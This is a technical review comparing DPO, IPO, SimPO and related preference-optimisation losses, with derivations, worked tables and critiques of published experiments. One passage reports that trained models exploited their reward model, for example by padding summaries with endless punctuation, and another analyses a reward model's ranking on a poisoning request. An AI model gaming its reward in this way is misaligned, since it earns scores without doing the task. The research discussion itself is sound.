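Strong preferences disturb the predicted p(i, j) when i and j both beat k almost every time, or both lose to it almost every time, because the prediction then depends on a small difference between two large score gaps. They don't disturb it when i almost always beats k and k almost always beats j. If p(i, k) and p(k, j) are both 0.99, the predicted p(i, j) is 0.9999, and its slope with respect to either one is only about 0.01.

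Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope has no upper limit in Bradley-Terry or any other smooth, symmetric model in which the probability rises steadily with the score difference, from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other. For Bradley-Terry, their formula for how much of the range is affected gives a slope above 2 in 7.4% of cases and above 10 in 0.3%, if p(i, k) and p(k, j) are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Steep slopes are rare unless real preferences cluster near the extremes.

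### A worked example

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the dataset has p(i, k) = 0.99 and p(k, j) = 0.02. Two training runs both reproduce p(k, j) exactly, but each misses p(i, k) by 1%, with one giving 0.9801 and the other 0.9999.

| Learned p(i, k) | Odds of i over k | Predicted p(i, j) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 | 0.501 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.669 | 22.4 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.953 | 44.6 |
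| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.995 | 48.5 |

One run ends with no preference between i and j, while the other almost always prefers i. The paper gives 0.96 for the 0.9999 case, and 0.95 for the same inputs a few pages later. Both figures are wrong, since about 0.95 is the result for 0.999. The conference poster by Xu and Kankanhalli gives the correct figure, 0.9951, so the effect is larger than the paper suggests.

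Going from 0.9801 to 0.9999 is a small change in probability, but it multiplies the odds of i over k by about 200, which adds 5.3 to their score difference. The score difference between i and j grows by the same 5.3, so Bradley-Terry does not amplify errors in the scores. With β = 0.1, the two runs differ by 53 in h, which is a big difference between two policies.

In practice, this difference barely affects the training loss. On a single hard label, the DPO loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.0201 when the implied agreement is 0.9801 and to 0.0001 when it is 0.9999. Two runs can therefore fit the labels almost equally well and still disagree about i and j. Ordinary hard labels make this worse because, if i and j each have one label in their favour against k, training keeps widening both gaps, and the prediction for i against j depends on which gap has grown faster.

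### How common the conditions are

To see how often near-unanimous preferences occur, Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on the 8,552 test pairs of the Helpful and Harmless dataset and converted the score differences into Bradley-Terry probabilities. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, while a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project did so in 2%. Doubling every score would push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any ranking, so these figures reflect the models' score scales as much as the preferences and do not measure how many people would agree.

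Xu and Kankanhalli also built a case in which the NVIDIA reward model favours a harmful response. A user asks how to poison someone without killing them. The dataset's chosen response asks why the user wants to know, and the rejected one gives long, harmful advice. The model prefers the chosen response with probability 0.9993. When the researchers added a sentence to the chosen response expressing reluctance to answer, that probability fell to 0.9820. They then cut the harmful advice to a brief suggestion. The model preferred the original chosen response to this suggestion with probability 0.95, but preferred the reluctant version to the suggestion with probability only 0.44.

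The example shows that two reasonable-looking probabilities can hide a wrong ranking. Adding the sentence lowered the reply's reward by about 3.3 points. The example is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry itself, because any model that ranks responses by those scores would produce the same wrong ranking.

The theorem also requires responses to the same prompt to be linked through comparisons with a third response. Most DPO preference datasets lack such links because nearly every prompt has just one pair, as the HelpSteer counts showed. For these datasets, predictions about unseen responses depend on how the network generalises from one prompt to another, which the theorem does not cover.

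Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that their result also matters for chatbot leaderboards, since Chatbot Arena uses Bradley-Terry to rank models from users' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing a very small fraction of the votes can change the order of the leading models. But this sensitivity to individual votes can arise between closely matched models without any strong preferences.

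### Dogs, cats and birds

A language model trained with DPO need not follow the Bradley-Terry rule when it answers questions, so Xu and Kankanhalli ran experiments to test the effect. They wrote synthetic training data in which a user asks which of two animals the model prefers. The chosen answer names one animal and the rejected answer the other. They used 20 templates for the questions and 30 for the answers.

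For each ordering of dog, cat and bird, the training data included comparisons of the first animal with the second and the second with the third, but none of the first with the third. The first animal won 99% of its comparisons with the second. The second animal's share of wins over the third varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The six orderings, 21 settings and three random seeds gave 378 training runs. Each run trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with β = 0.1. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals, and 200 times between the second and third.

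Some learned preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a comparatively small change in the training data. Models with similar preferences on one of the two tested pairs could differ widely on the other. These jumps are too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error with 200 answers is at most 3.5 percentage points. The researchers saw similar shifts in a second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha.

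In a control on Llama, the first animal won only half of its comparisons with the second. Bradley-Terry then predicts that the two animals do equally well against the third. The preference for the first animal over the third did tend to move in proportion to the preference for the second over the third, and the abrupt shifts became less prominent. This is the best evidence in the paper that the 99% preference contributes to those shifts.

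The location of the jumps fits the theory less well. If a model learned the training probabilities exactly, the first animal's predicted share against the third would rise from 0 to 0.84 as the second animal's share rose from 0 to 0.05. The slope would fall below 1 once the second animal's share passed about 0.09, so only two of the 21 settings lie in the steep region. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that not all the large changes occurred where the theory predicts. They suspect that biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation are responsible, and leave the question to later work.

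They argue that the mismatch does not contradict their analysis, because the analysis concerns the probabilities a model has learned and not how it learned them. That defence is only partly convincing. A jump outside the steep region means that the learned probabilities did not follow the Bradley-Terry rule, so something else must have caused it. One possible cause is that the design uses different prompts, "dog or cat?" and "dog or bird?", while DPO's reward identity links responses only within a prompt. The loss therefore does not require "dog" to have the same score in both.

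### Weaker preferences or longer rankings

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either model dominant preferences faithfully and accept less stable predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences to gain stability. Faithful modelling may suit a system used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that weakening the preferences may be better for general-purpose models, which have to handle many unfamiliar comparisons.

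Raising β in DPO would not weaken a preference, because the optimal policy's implied preference probability matches the labels at any β. Weakening it requires changing the labels, stopping training early or using a loss that limits the gap between the two responses' implied rewards.

They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by picking the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the exponentials of three responses' scores are 6, 3 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45.

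Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the region of steep slopes is smaller for rankings than for pairs, and argue that it shrinks further as rankings get longer. They note that longer rankings cost more to collect. They did not test the idea by training a model on rankings.

The theorem supports this proposal less than it seems to. For rankings, it concerns how the probability of one complete ranking responds to the probabilities of others. Three responses have six possible rankings and five have 120, so each ranking's probability tends to be smaller and has less room to change. But the relation between pairs stays the same. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes the defining property of Plackett-Luce, Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative chance of choosing one item over another does not depend on what else is available. The prediction for i against j is therefore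 as sensitive to the other two pairwise probabilities as before. Rankings could still help because a ranking of i, j and k compares i with j directly.

Neither the analysis nor the proposed remedy applies to cyclic preferences, as Xu and Kankanhalli point out.

### A short derivation: DPO and IPO near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli trained their models only with DPO, but the optimal gaps of DPO and IPO suggest that the two losses should behave differently near certainty. DPO's optimal gap is logit(p)/β, and IPO's is (p − 1/2)/τ, where τ is IPO's regularisation strength. Differentiating each with respect to p gives

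DPO: dh/dp = 1 / ( β · p · (1 − p) )

IPO: dh/dp = 1/τ.

| Agreement p | DPO slope at β = 0.1 | IPO slope at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 10,010 | 10 |

β and τ are on different scales, so the values are best compared within each column. An error of one percentage point in p changes DPO's optimal gap about 25 times as much near 0.99 as near 0.5. The same error changes IPO's optimal gap equally at every p.

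The same difference also appears on unseen pairs. If each loss reaches its optimum on the two labelled pairs in the earlier example, changing p(i, k) from 0.9801 to 0.9999 moves the gap between i and j from 0.05 to 53 under DPO, and from 0.001 to 0.199 under IPO. The drawback of IPO is that it also barely distinguishes a real preference of 98% from one of 99.99%.

IPO's constant slope also holds with more than two responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) derive IPO's optimal policy for any number of responses. They find that each response's log-probability depends linearly on its average chance of beating the responses sampled for comparison. Changing one preference by a given amount therefore has the same effect whether that preference is weak or near-certain, though the size of the effect depends on how often the data include the opposing response.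 The paper also proves that IPO can rank responses differently when annotators are shown a different sample of responses, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

No experiment appears to have tested the predicted contrast by training with both losses on the same pairs while raising agreement towards 1. The nearest is a small numerical study in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024). It used three responses, with the second preferred to the first and the third to the second, and then added the implied preference for the third over the first. With IPO, the extra label reduced the gap between the first and third responses from 2 times the target to 4/3 times, although it should have increased confidence that the third was better. With a version of DPO that has a finite optimum because of an added penalty, the gap did not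 perceptibly change.

That result counts against IPO on unseen pairs, but it concerns a different weakness. Fisch and colleagues varied which pairs had labels, not how many annotators agreed, and they solved for three probabilities directly instead of training a language model. Repeating the animal experiment with IPO would be a more direct test.

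## IPO: training every pair towards the same finite gap

When labels are unanimous, DPO has no finite target gap, because the logit of 1 is infinite. In October 2023, Azar and colleagues released IPO, which replaces the logit with a function that stays finite. They derived it by writing RLHF and DPO as special cases of a broader objective that lets this function be chosen freely.

### The objective behind DPO and IPO

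The broader objective is called Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The response y comes from the policy, and the response it is compared with, y′, comes from a fixed distribution μ. In practice μ is whatever process produced the responses in the dataset. The term p(y ≻ y′) is the share of annotators who would prefer y to y′. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much a given share adds to the objective. The constant τ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference policy, as β does in DPO.

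The best policy follows from the same steps as in the derivation of DPO. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) over rivals drawn from μ. This average takes the place of the reward, so the optimum is π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/τ ), rescaled to add up to 1. The log-ratio gap between any two responses is then

h = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / τ.

If Ψ is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) is the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the alternative responses y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the optimum. The objective is then the same one that RLHF maximises and that DPO optimises without training a separate reward model.

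IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. This makes g(y) the average win rate of y against responses from μ, so training maximises the policy's win rate against the fixed policy μ, minus a KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty never becomes negligible.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under both μ and the reference policy, and everyone prefers the first. Moving all the probability to the preferred response raises the win rate from 0.5 to 0.75 but adds a KL penalty of 0.69τ. At τ = 1 the penalty outweighs the gain, and the best policy gives the preferred response a probability of only 62%. That probability is 51% at τ = 10 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum is 100% regardless of the strength of the KL penalty.

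The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" because it does not assume Bradley-Terry. This description fits the objective, which makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. But IPO still reduces each response to a single number, its average win rate, and compares responses by the differences between these numbers, so it cannot reproduce a cycle any better than DPO can.

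### Why hard labels are enough on average

IPO's ideal gap depends on the difference between two win rates, and nobody knows those. The dataset has only a record of which response won. An obvious way to train would be to minimise the squared distance between h and the ideal gap,

( h − [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ] / τ )²,

where p(y ≻ μ) is the win rate of y. Azar and colleagues show that training can put a hard label in place of the bracket. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. The loss becomes

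( h − I/τ )².

This looks wrong at first. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under μ, and 80% of annotators prefer the first. The win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, so the bracket should be 0.3, yet the average label is 0.8. The discrepancy disappears once each comparison counts in both orders. In the reverse order the gap is −h and the average label is 0.2. Minimising

( h − 0.8/τ )² + ( −h − 0.2/τ )²

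gives h = 0.3/τ, which is the ideal gap.

The proof extends this to any number of responses, provided that both members of each pair are independent draws from μ. The two losses then differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, because h splits into one term for each response. Training therefore depends on the labels only through how often each response wins on average, which can be estimated from many single labels even though none of them records a probability.

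Each preference in the dataset therefore contributes two terms, ( h − 1/τ )² with the chosen response first and h² with the order reversed. Their sum is 2 · ( h − 1/(2τ) )² plus a constant, which leaves the loss that developers use:

L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2τ) )² ].

Using both orders also reduces the variance of the loss. Some papers, including the survey just mentioned, write the loss as ( τh − 1/2 )². This form has its minimum in the same place, but its values are multiplied by τ², which makes them 100 times smaller at τ = 0.1, so loss curves from the two forms are not comparable.

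### Weak and strong pairs under IPO

Suppose again that many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them prefers the chosen response. Each dissenting label reverses the sign of the gap, so the average loss is

L(h) = p · ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − p) · ( h + 1/(2τ) )².

Its slope is 2h − (2p − 1)/τ, which is zero at

h = (2p − 1) / (2τ).

The best gap is the average of the targets, which are 1/(2τ) for each vote in favour and −1/(2τ) for each vote against. For a prompt with only two responses, this holds however often μ produces each one. Chen and colleagues found that with more responses, the best gap also depends on which competing responses μ produces.

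The table compares the two losses. When a preference is close to 50/50, DPO's best gap is about four times IPO's if β = τ, so the last column uses β = 0.4 to make the two gaps similar for weak preferences.

| Agreement p | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | infinite | infinite |

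Even after this adjustment, the two losses diverge above 80% agreement. Under IPO, a preference can raise the odds of the chosen response by at most a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

The targets in the IPO column vary with preference strength only where labels for a pair repeat or conflict. An ordinary dataset has one hard label per pair, so the bottom row applies to every pair and every target is 5.

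IPO can still produce graded gaps if the network is unable to treat each pair separately. Suppose annotators compare a short and a long answer to each of 100 prompts and prefer the short one 80 times. If the network can learn only a general tendency towards short answers, IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 3 in their favour, the same as if 80% of annotators had preferred the short answer to a single prompt. A network that can memorise all 100 pairs will instead reach a gap of 5 in favour of the preferred answer in each pair, including the 20 where that is the long one. Large models trained for several epochs can memorise many pairs, so how much grading survives in practice is uncertain.

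*C2-DPO* (2025) derives IPO as a classification method that assigns every pair the same soft label, σ(1/2), or about 0.62. On DPO's scale, IPO therefore treats each recorded win as though 62% of annotators had agreed with it.

Rho concludes that IPO amplifies the training signal from pairs whose true reward difference is below 1/2 and dampens the signal from those above it. This describes the effect well if the Bradley-Terry reward is the right measure of strength. A difference of 1/2 corresponds to 62% agreement, so IPO pushes only pairs close to a toss-up too far and doesn't push most clear preferences far enough. At β = τ = 0.1, an 80% preference should have a gap of 13.9 by this measure, but IPO trains it towards a gap of 5.

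By IPO's own measure, the same pair moves too far, because its ideal gap is only 3. The same is true of every other pair with less than 100% agreement. For example, a pair with 55% agreement should have a gap of 0.5 but gets a gap of 5. Whether IPO overshoots or undershoots on a moderately strong pair therefore depends on which objective one thinks is right, but it overshoots on the weakest pairs by either measure.

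Rho also contrasts IPO with DPO, which "attempts to match the true explicit reward margin". This description of DPO holds only when the same pair is labelled more than once. With a single hard label, training to convergence would widen a weak pair's gap more under DPO than under IPO.

IPO's pull on h is proportional to the remaining distance to the target, 1/(2τ) − h. The pull is the same for all pairs at the start, weakens steadily as h approaches the target, and reverses if h overshoots. With a target of 5, if training on other pairs raises an easy pair's gap to 10, IPO pulls it back as hard as it pulls a new pair forward, whereas DPO never pulls a pair back. A pair whose gap has fallen to −15 exerts four times its initial pull, and the pull keeps growing with distance, whereas DPO's weight on such a pair can never exceed twice its starting value. IPO is therefore gentler on pairs the policy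 has already separated, but it is affected more by mislabelled pairs that the rest of the data push far below zero.

The fixed target has another drawback when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. IPO trains the policy's own gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities towards the reference policy's gap plus 1/(2τ). If the reference gap is −20 and τ is 0.1, training stops at −15, with the rejected response still about three million times as likely as the chosen one. DPO with a hard label would in principle eventually reverse that order, whereas IPO can do so only if τ is below 0.025.

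### Tests on small bandit problems

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandits, which are problems with a few fixed actions, here standing in for responses. There was no prompt. The policy was a table with one adjustable number per action, so neither language nor generalisation could affect the outcome.

The main experiment had three actions, a, b and c, and three labels, which preferred a to b, b to c, and a to c. The researchers trained the policy for 18,000 steps with each loss, at several strengths of regularisation, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO always ended with all the probability on a. IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong and moved towards a as it weakened.

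The formula for the optimum shows how strongly it depends on τ. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's optimal probabilities for a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. The log-probability gaps between them cannot all equal 1/(2τ), because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two.

DPO goes to the extreme here because action a never loses. It also drives the probability of an action that never wins towards zero. Azar and colleagues expect the second case to be much more common in real data, where the range of possible responses is huge and many appear only once. They argue that a policy should stay close to its reference exactly where there is so little evidence. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, every rejected response is an action that never wins.

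A further test used four actions with known preference probabilities. Each cell below gives the probability that the row action is preferred to the column action.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first three actions, y₁, y₂ and y₃, beat one another in a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picked y₄, while DPO picked y₁ because its 0.99 probability of beating y₂ skewed the result.

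The matrix explains IPO's choice but not the one reported for DPO. If μ is uniform, the average win rates of y₁ to y₄ are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, and IPO's optimal policy gives y₄ a probability of 78%. When every pair appears equally often, the minimum of DPO's loss ranks actions by their total wins. Against its three rivals, y₄ has 2.25 expected wins and y₁ has 1.49, so DPO should also pick y₄. Making the win over y₂ more certain would not help y₁, because a single rival contributes at most one expected win.

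The reported explanation fits the ΨPO objective with the logit better than it fits DPO's loss. The two coincide only when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which cyclic preferences cannot do. Even under the ΨPO objective, the average logit is 0.82 for y₄ and 0.60 for y₁. The probability of y₁'s near-certain win would have to rise from 0.99 to about 0.996 for y₁ to have the higher average.

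The paper also reports that DPO failed to return towards the uniform reference policy as regularisation grew stronger. That is puzzling too, because none of the probabilities is 0 or 1, so DPO's gaps should shrink in proportion. The ranking might be due to a misprint in the matrix or to uneven sampling, since y₁ would look better if the data compared y₁ and y₄ mainly with y₂ and hardly ever with each other. Until someone reproduces the result, the three-action experiment is the better evidence for IPO, and it shows only that a finite target stops a policy from becoming deterministic.

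### Responses outside the data

IPO limits the gap between responses that the dataset compares, but it doesn't limit the probability of any other response. Azar and colleagues prove that a single policy minimises the loss, but only if μ, the policy that generated the compared responses, can produce every response that the reference policy can. Otherwise, as with DPO, many policies can reach the lowest loss, and their appendix gives an example.

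Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the preference data only compare the first two. Everyone prefers the first, and τ is 1. The loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy makes the first response about 1.65 times as likely as the second. The policy can therefore reach the minimum by giving the three responses probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0%, or of 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%.

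If the policy were a lookup table starting from the reference, training would not reach the second solution, because nothing in the loss would change the third response's entry. But in a language model all responses share the same parameters, so training on the first two also moves the third, and the loss does not penalise this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related criticism that IPO controls the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses but not how far either one drifts from its reference probability.

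In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that if the reference policy lacks global coverage, a policy can minimise IPO's loss perfectly and still score minus infinity on the objective of reward minus KL penalty. The reference policy has global coverage if no policy can make any response more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. The score is minus infinity when the policy gives some probability to a response that the reference policy would never produce.

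A language model normally gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so the infinity is a limiting case. The fixed number in the definition is then finite but extremely large, which makes guarantees that depend on it weak. The theorem also shows only that some minimiser is bad, not that training will find it.

RLHF is safer in this respect because it measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy itself generates. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, regardless of which responses the data cover. With scores between −3 and 3 and β = 0.1, this limit is 60.

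Their remedy keeps the loss on preference pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, but the model has to generate them during training. They tried the remedy with DPO on Reddit summaries. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. In theory, IPO would also benefit, but they did not test it.

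### Whether the gap is a sum or an average over tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. IPO's formula, as written, uses this sum, so the target of 5 at τ = 0.1 is the same for responses of any length. Two 10-token answers can reach it if the log-probability of each token rises by 0.25 in the chosen answer and falls by 0.25 in the rejected one. Two 100-token answers can reach it with changes of only 0.025 per token.

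The original paper had no language-model experiments and did not discuss the alternative of dividing each response's log-ratio by its length. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), including Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* that Hugging Face's widely used implementation averaged in this way. With averaging, the target applies to the gap per token, so a target of 5 for two 100-token answers amounts to a total gap of 500.

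The choice matters more for IPO than for DPO because rescaling h changes where the policy stops in IPO, whereas in DPO with hard labels it changes only how quickly the policy moves.

Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the two versions by training Llama2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and scoring the results with a reward model. They tried five values of τ for each version, and the best was 0.01 for summed IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO. These values give target gaps of 50 for the whole response and 1.67 per token, which are equivalent when both summaries in a pair are 30 tokens long. The tuned versions therefore had broadly similar total target gaps on short texts, although their values of τ differed by a factor of 30.

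In the same experiment, ordinary DPO did best at β = 0.1, where a pair with 99% agreement has an ideal gap of 46. Summed IPO at its best setting moved every pair towards a gap of 50. Well-tuned IPO therefore does not necessarily train towards smaller gaps than DPO, and the smaller gaps for IPO in the comparison at β = τ = 0.1 are mostly due to the choice of τ.

With averaging, reward rose more slowly and peaked higher, then settled near the level of the summed version. During the first epoch and a half, the averaged versions of both losses earned higher rewards for summaries of a given length. Later in training, all four methods, including both versions of IPO despite its finite target, began to exploit the reward model, for instance by ending summaries with endless punctuation. The averaged versions did so more. The same reward model had also ranked the training pairs, so we cannot tell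 from its scores whether people would have liked the summaries better.

According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the setting named beta is τ when a developer selects the IPO loss, and its default is 0.1. The documentation does not mention averaging over tokens. If the code still averages, as it did in 2024, that default sets a target of 5 per token. For two 30-token summaries, this adds up to a gap of 150, three times what worked best in the summarisation experiment. A developer who reads the formula literally would expect a total gap of 5.

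## SimPO and ORPO: losses without a reference model

DPO and IPO measure how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model. SimPO and ORPO remove that model and score responses with the probabilities of the model being trained. This saves memory and computation, but it removes the term that ties the policy to its starting point. SimPO relies on cautious training settings instead, and ORPO relies on imitating the chosen responses. Neither loss uses p, an external reward gap or a strength label.

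### SimPO's reward and target margin

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) object that DPO raises the chosen response's probability relative to the reference policy, while generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and examined the training pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of these pairs, the chosen response still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

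SimPO therefore uses that average as its reward:

r(x, y) = ( β / |y| ) · log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ) ],

with a positive constant γ as the target margin. The averaging matters a great deal. When Meng and colleagues used the sum instead, the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral-7B model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

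*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports that β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally work well. This β is on a different scale from DPO's because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two 100-token responses, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability gap by 0.02, whereas DPO's usual setting multiplies it by 0.1. Dividing γ by β gives the margin in log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin is 0.5, at which a typical token of the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

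DPO already has a margin that differs from pair to pair, because the reference policy's gap between the two responses sets it. Meng and colleagues think this is why adding a constant margin γ to DPO did not help. The win rate barely changed for one Mistral model (15.1% to 15.2%) and fell for another (26.8% to 23.0%).

Dropping the reference policy also changes how pairs are weighted at the start of training. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of one half. In SimPO, the weight is σ(γ − gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and this gap already varies between pairs in the starting model. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.73 if the two responses have equal average log-probabilities per token, 0.88 if the chosen response's average is 0.5 lower, and 0.5 if it is 0.5 higher. These initial differences in weight come from the starting model's log-probabilities,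 not from how strongly annotators preferred one response.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, describe SimPO as DPO with a constant reference policy, a margin and length normalisation, and warn that training it to convergence is unsafe. With one hard label per pair, DPO has no finite optimum either. But where labels conflict, DPO's optimum is a gap measured from the reference policy, while SimPO's optimum does not depend on the starting model.

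According to Meng and colleagues, a small learning rate and varied data are the main things that keep SimPO near its starting point in practice. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, increasing the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to 57.4%. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed hardly any such trade-off.

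### Weak preferences grow proportionately more

Let d now stand for SimPO's reward gap, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). If a share p of many annotators prefers the chosen response, the average loss on the pair is

L(d) = −p · log σ( d − γ ) − (1 − p) · log σ( −d − γ ).

The margin appears with the same sign in both terms because SimPO subtracts it from whichever response won. Setting the slope to zero gives

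p · σ( γ − d ) = (1 − p) · σ( γ + d ).

Writing o for the odds p / (1 − p), the solution is

e^d = [ (o − 1) + √( (o − 1)² + 4 · o · e^(−2γ) ) ] / ( 2 · e^(−γ) ).

At γ = 0 this reduces to d = logit(p), the Bradley-Terry reward difference. The table shows how a margin changes it.

| Agreement p | Best d at γ = 0 | Best d at γ = 1 | Increase from γ = 0 to 1 | Best d at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
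| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 81% | 2.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.15 | 55% | 4.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 41% | 5.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.59 | 22% | 7.58 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | – | infinite |

The margin adds more to the gap for strong preferences than for weak ones, but never more than γ. With γ = 1, it adds 0.99 at 99% agreement and 0.33 at 60%. Proportionally, however, the gap grows most for weak preferences. Just above 50% agreement, the margin multiplies the gap by (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 1.9 at γ = 1 and 10.5 at γ = 3. With γ = 3, a 60% majority ends up with the gap that Bradley-Terry would assign to 91% agreement.

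The distortion arises because the probabilities SimPO's formula gives to the two possible winners sum to less than 1. If two responses have equal rewards and γ is 1, each has a 27% chance of beating the other. The remaining 46% could be the chance that annotators call a tie. On that reading, SimPO assumes that annotators can declare a tie and record a win only when one response is clearly better. Most preference data don't fit this assumption, since annotators usually have to pick a winner however close the responses are. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) makes the related criticism that a rigid margin cannot adapt to ambiguous pairs.

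A tie (p = 0.5) also has a different effect than in DPO, which leaves the pair where the reference policy had it. SimPO moves the two responses towards equal average log-probabilities, even if there was good reason for the starting model to favour one of them. Whenever p is above 0.5, SimPO's optimum gives the chosen response the higher average log-probability, whereas DPO's optimum can leave it less likely than the rejected response if the preference is weak.

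These optima matter only where labels for the same or similar pairs conflict. With a single hard label, the push on d has weight σ(γ − d), which is positive at every finite gap. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that SimPO keeps pushing after the chosen response has become the more likely one, and states that this lasts until the average log-probabilities differ by at least γ/β. The push in fact continues past that point, where its weight is still one half, the same as at the start of DPO. SimPO's γ therefore makes the updates fade later, whereas IPO's target stops them.

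### Experiments on the size of the margin

Some margin seems to help. When Meng and colleagues set γ to zero, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for the publicly released instruction-tuned version. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell, while the win rate first rose and then fell. The best γ in their four main settings ranged from 0.3 to 1.6.

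Fan and colleagues tested whether the right margin depends on the data. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO, using the "low gap" and "high gap" categories from β-DPO, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Following the earlier finding about β, they used a small β for low-gap data and a large β for high-gap data.

| Training pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
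| Low gap | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

The largest margin, γ, ruined the model on the low-gap pairs, but γ hardly mattered on the high-gap pairs, where the largest value performed slightly better than the others. Fan and colleagues conclude that γ should match the gaps already in the data and be smaller for close pairs.

The different values of β make that conclusion doubtful. In log-probability per token, the low-gap margins are 3, 1.5 and 0.5 and the high-gap margins are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the largest high-gap margin is close to the smallest low-gap one. A margin of 3 means that a typical chosen token is 20 times as probable as a typical rejected one, and no high-gap run used a margin near that size. The collapse could be due to the margin per token rather than the type of pair.

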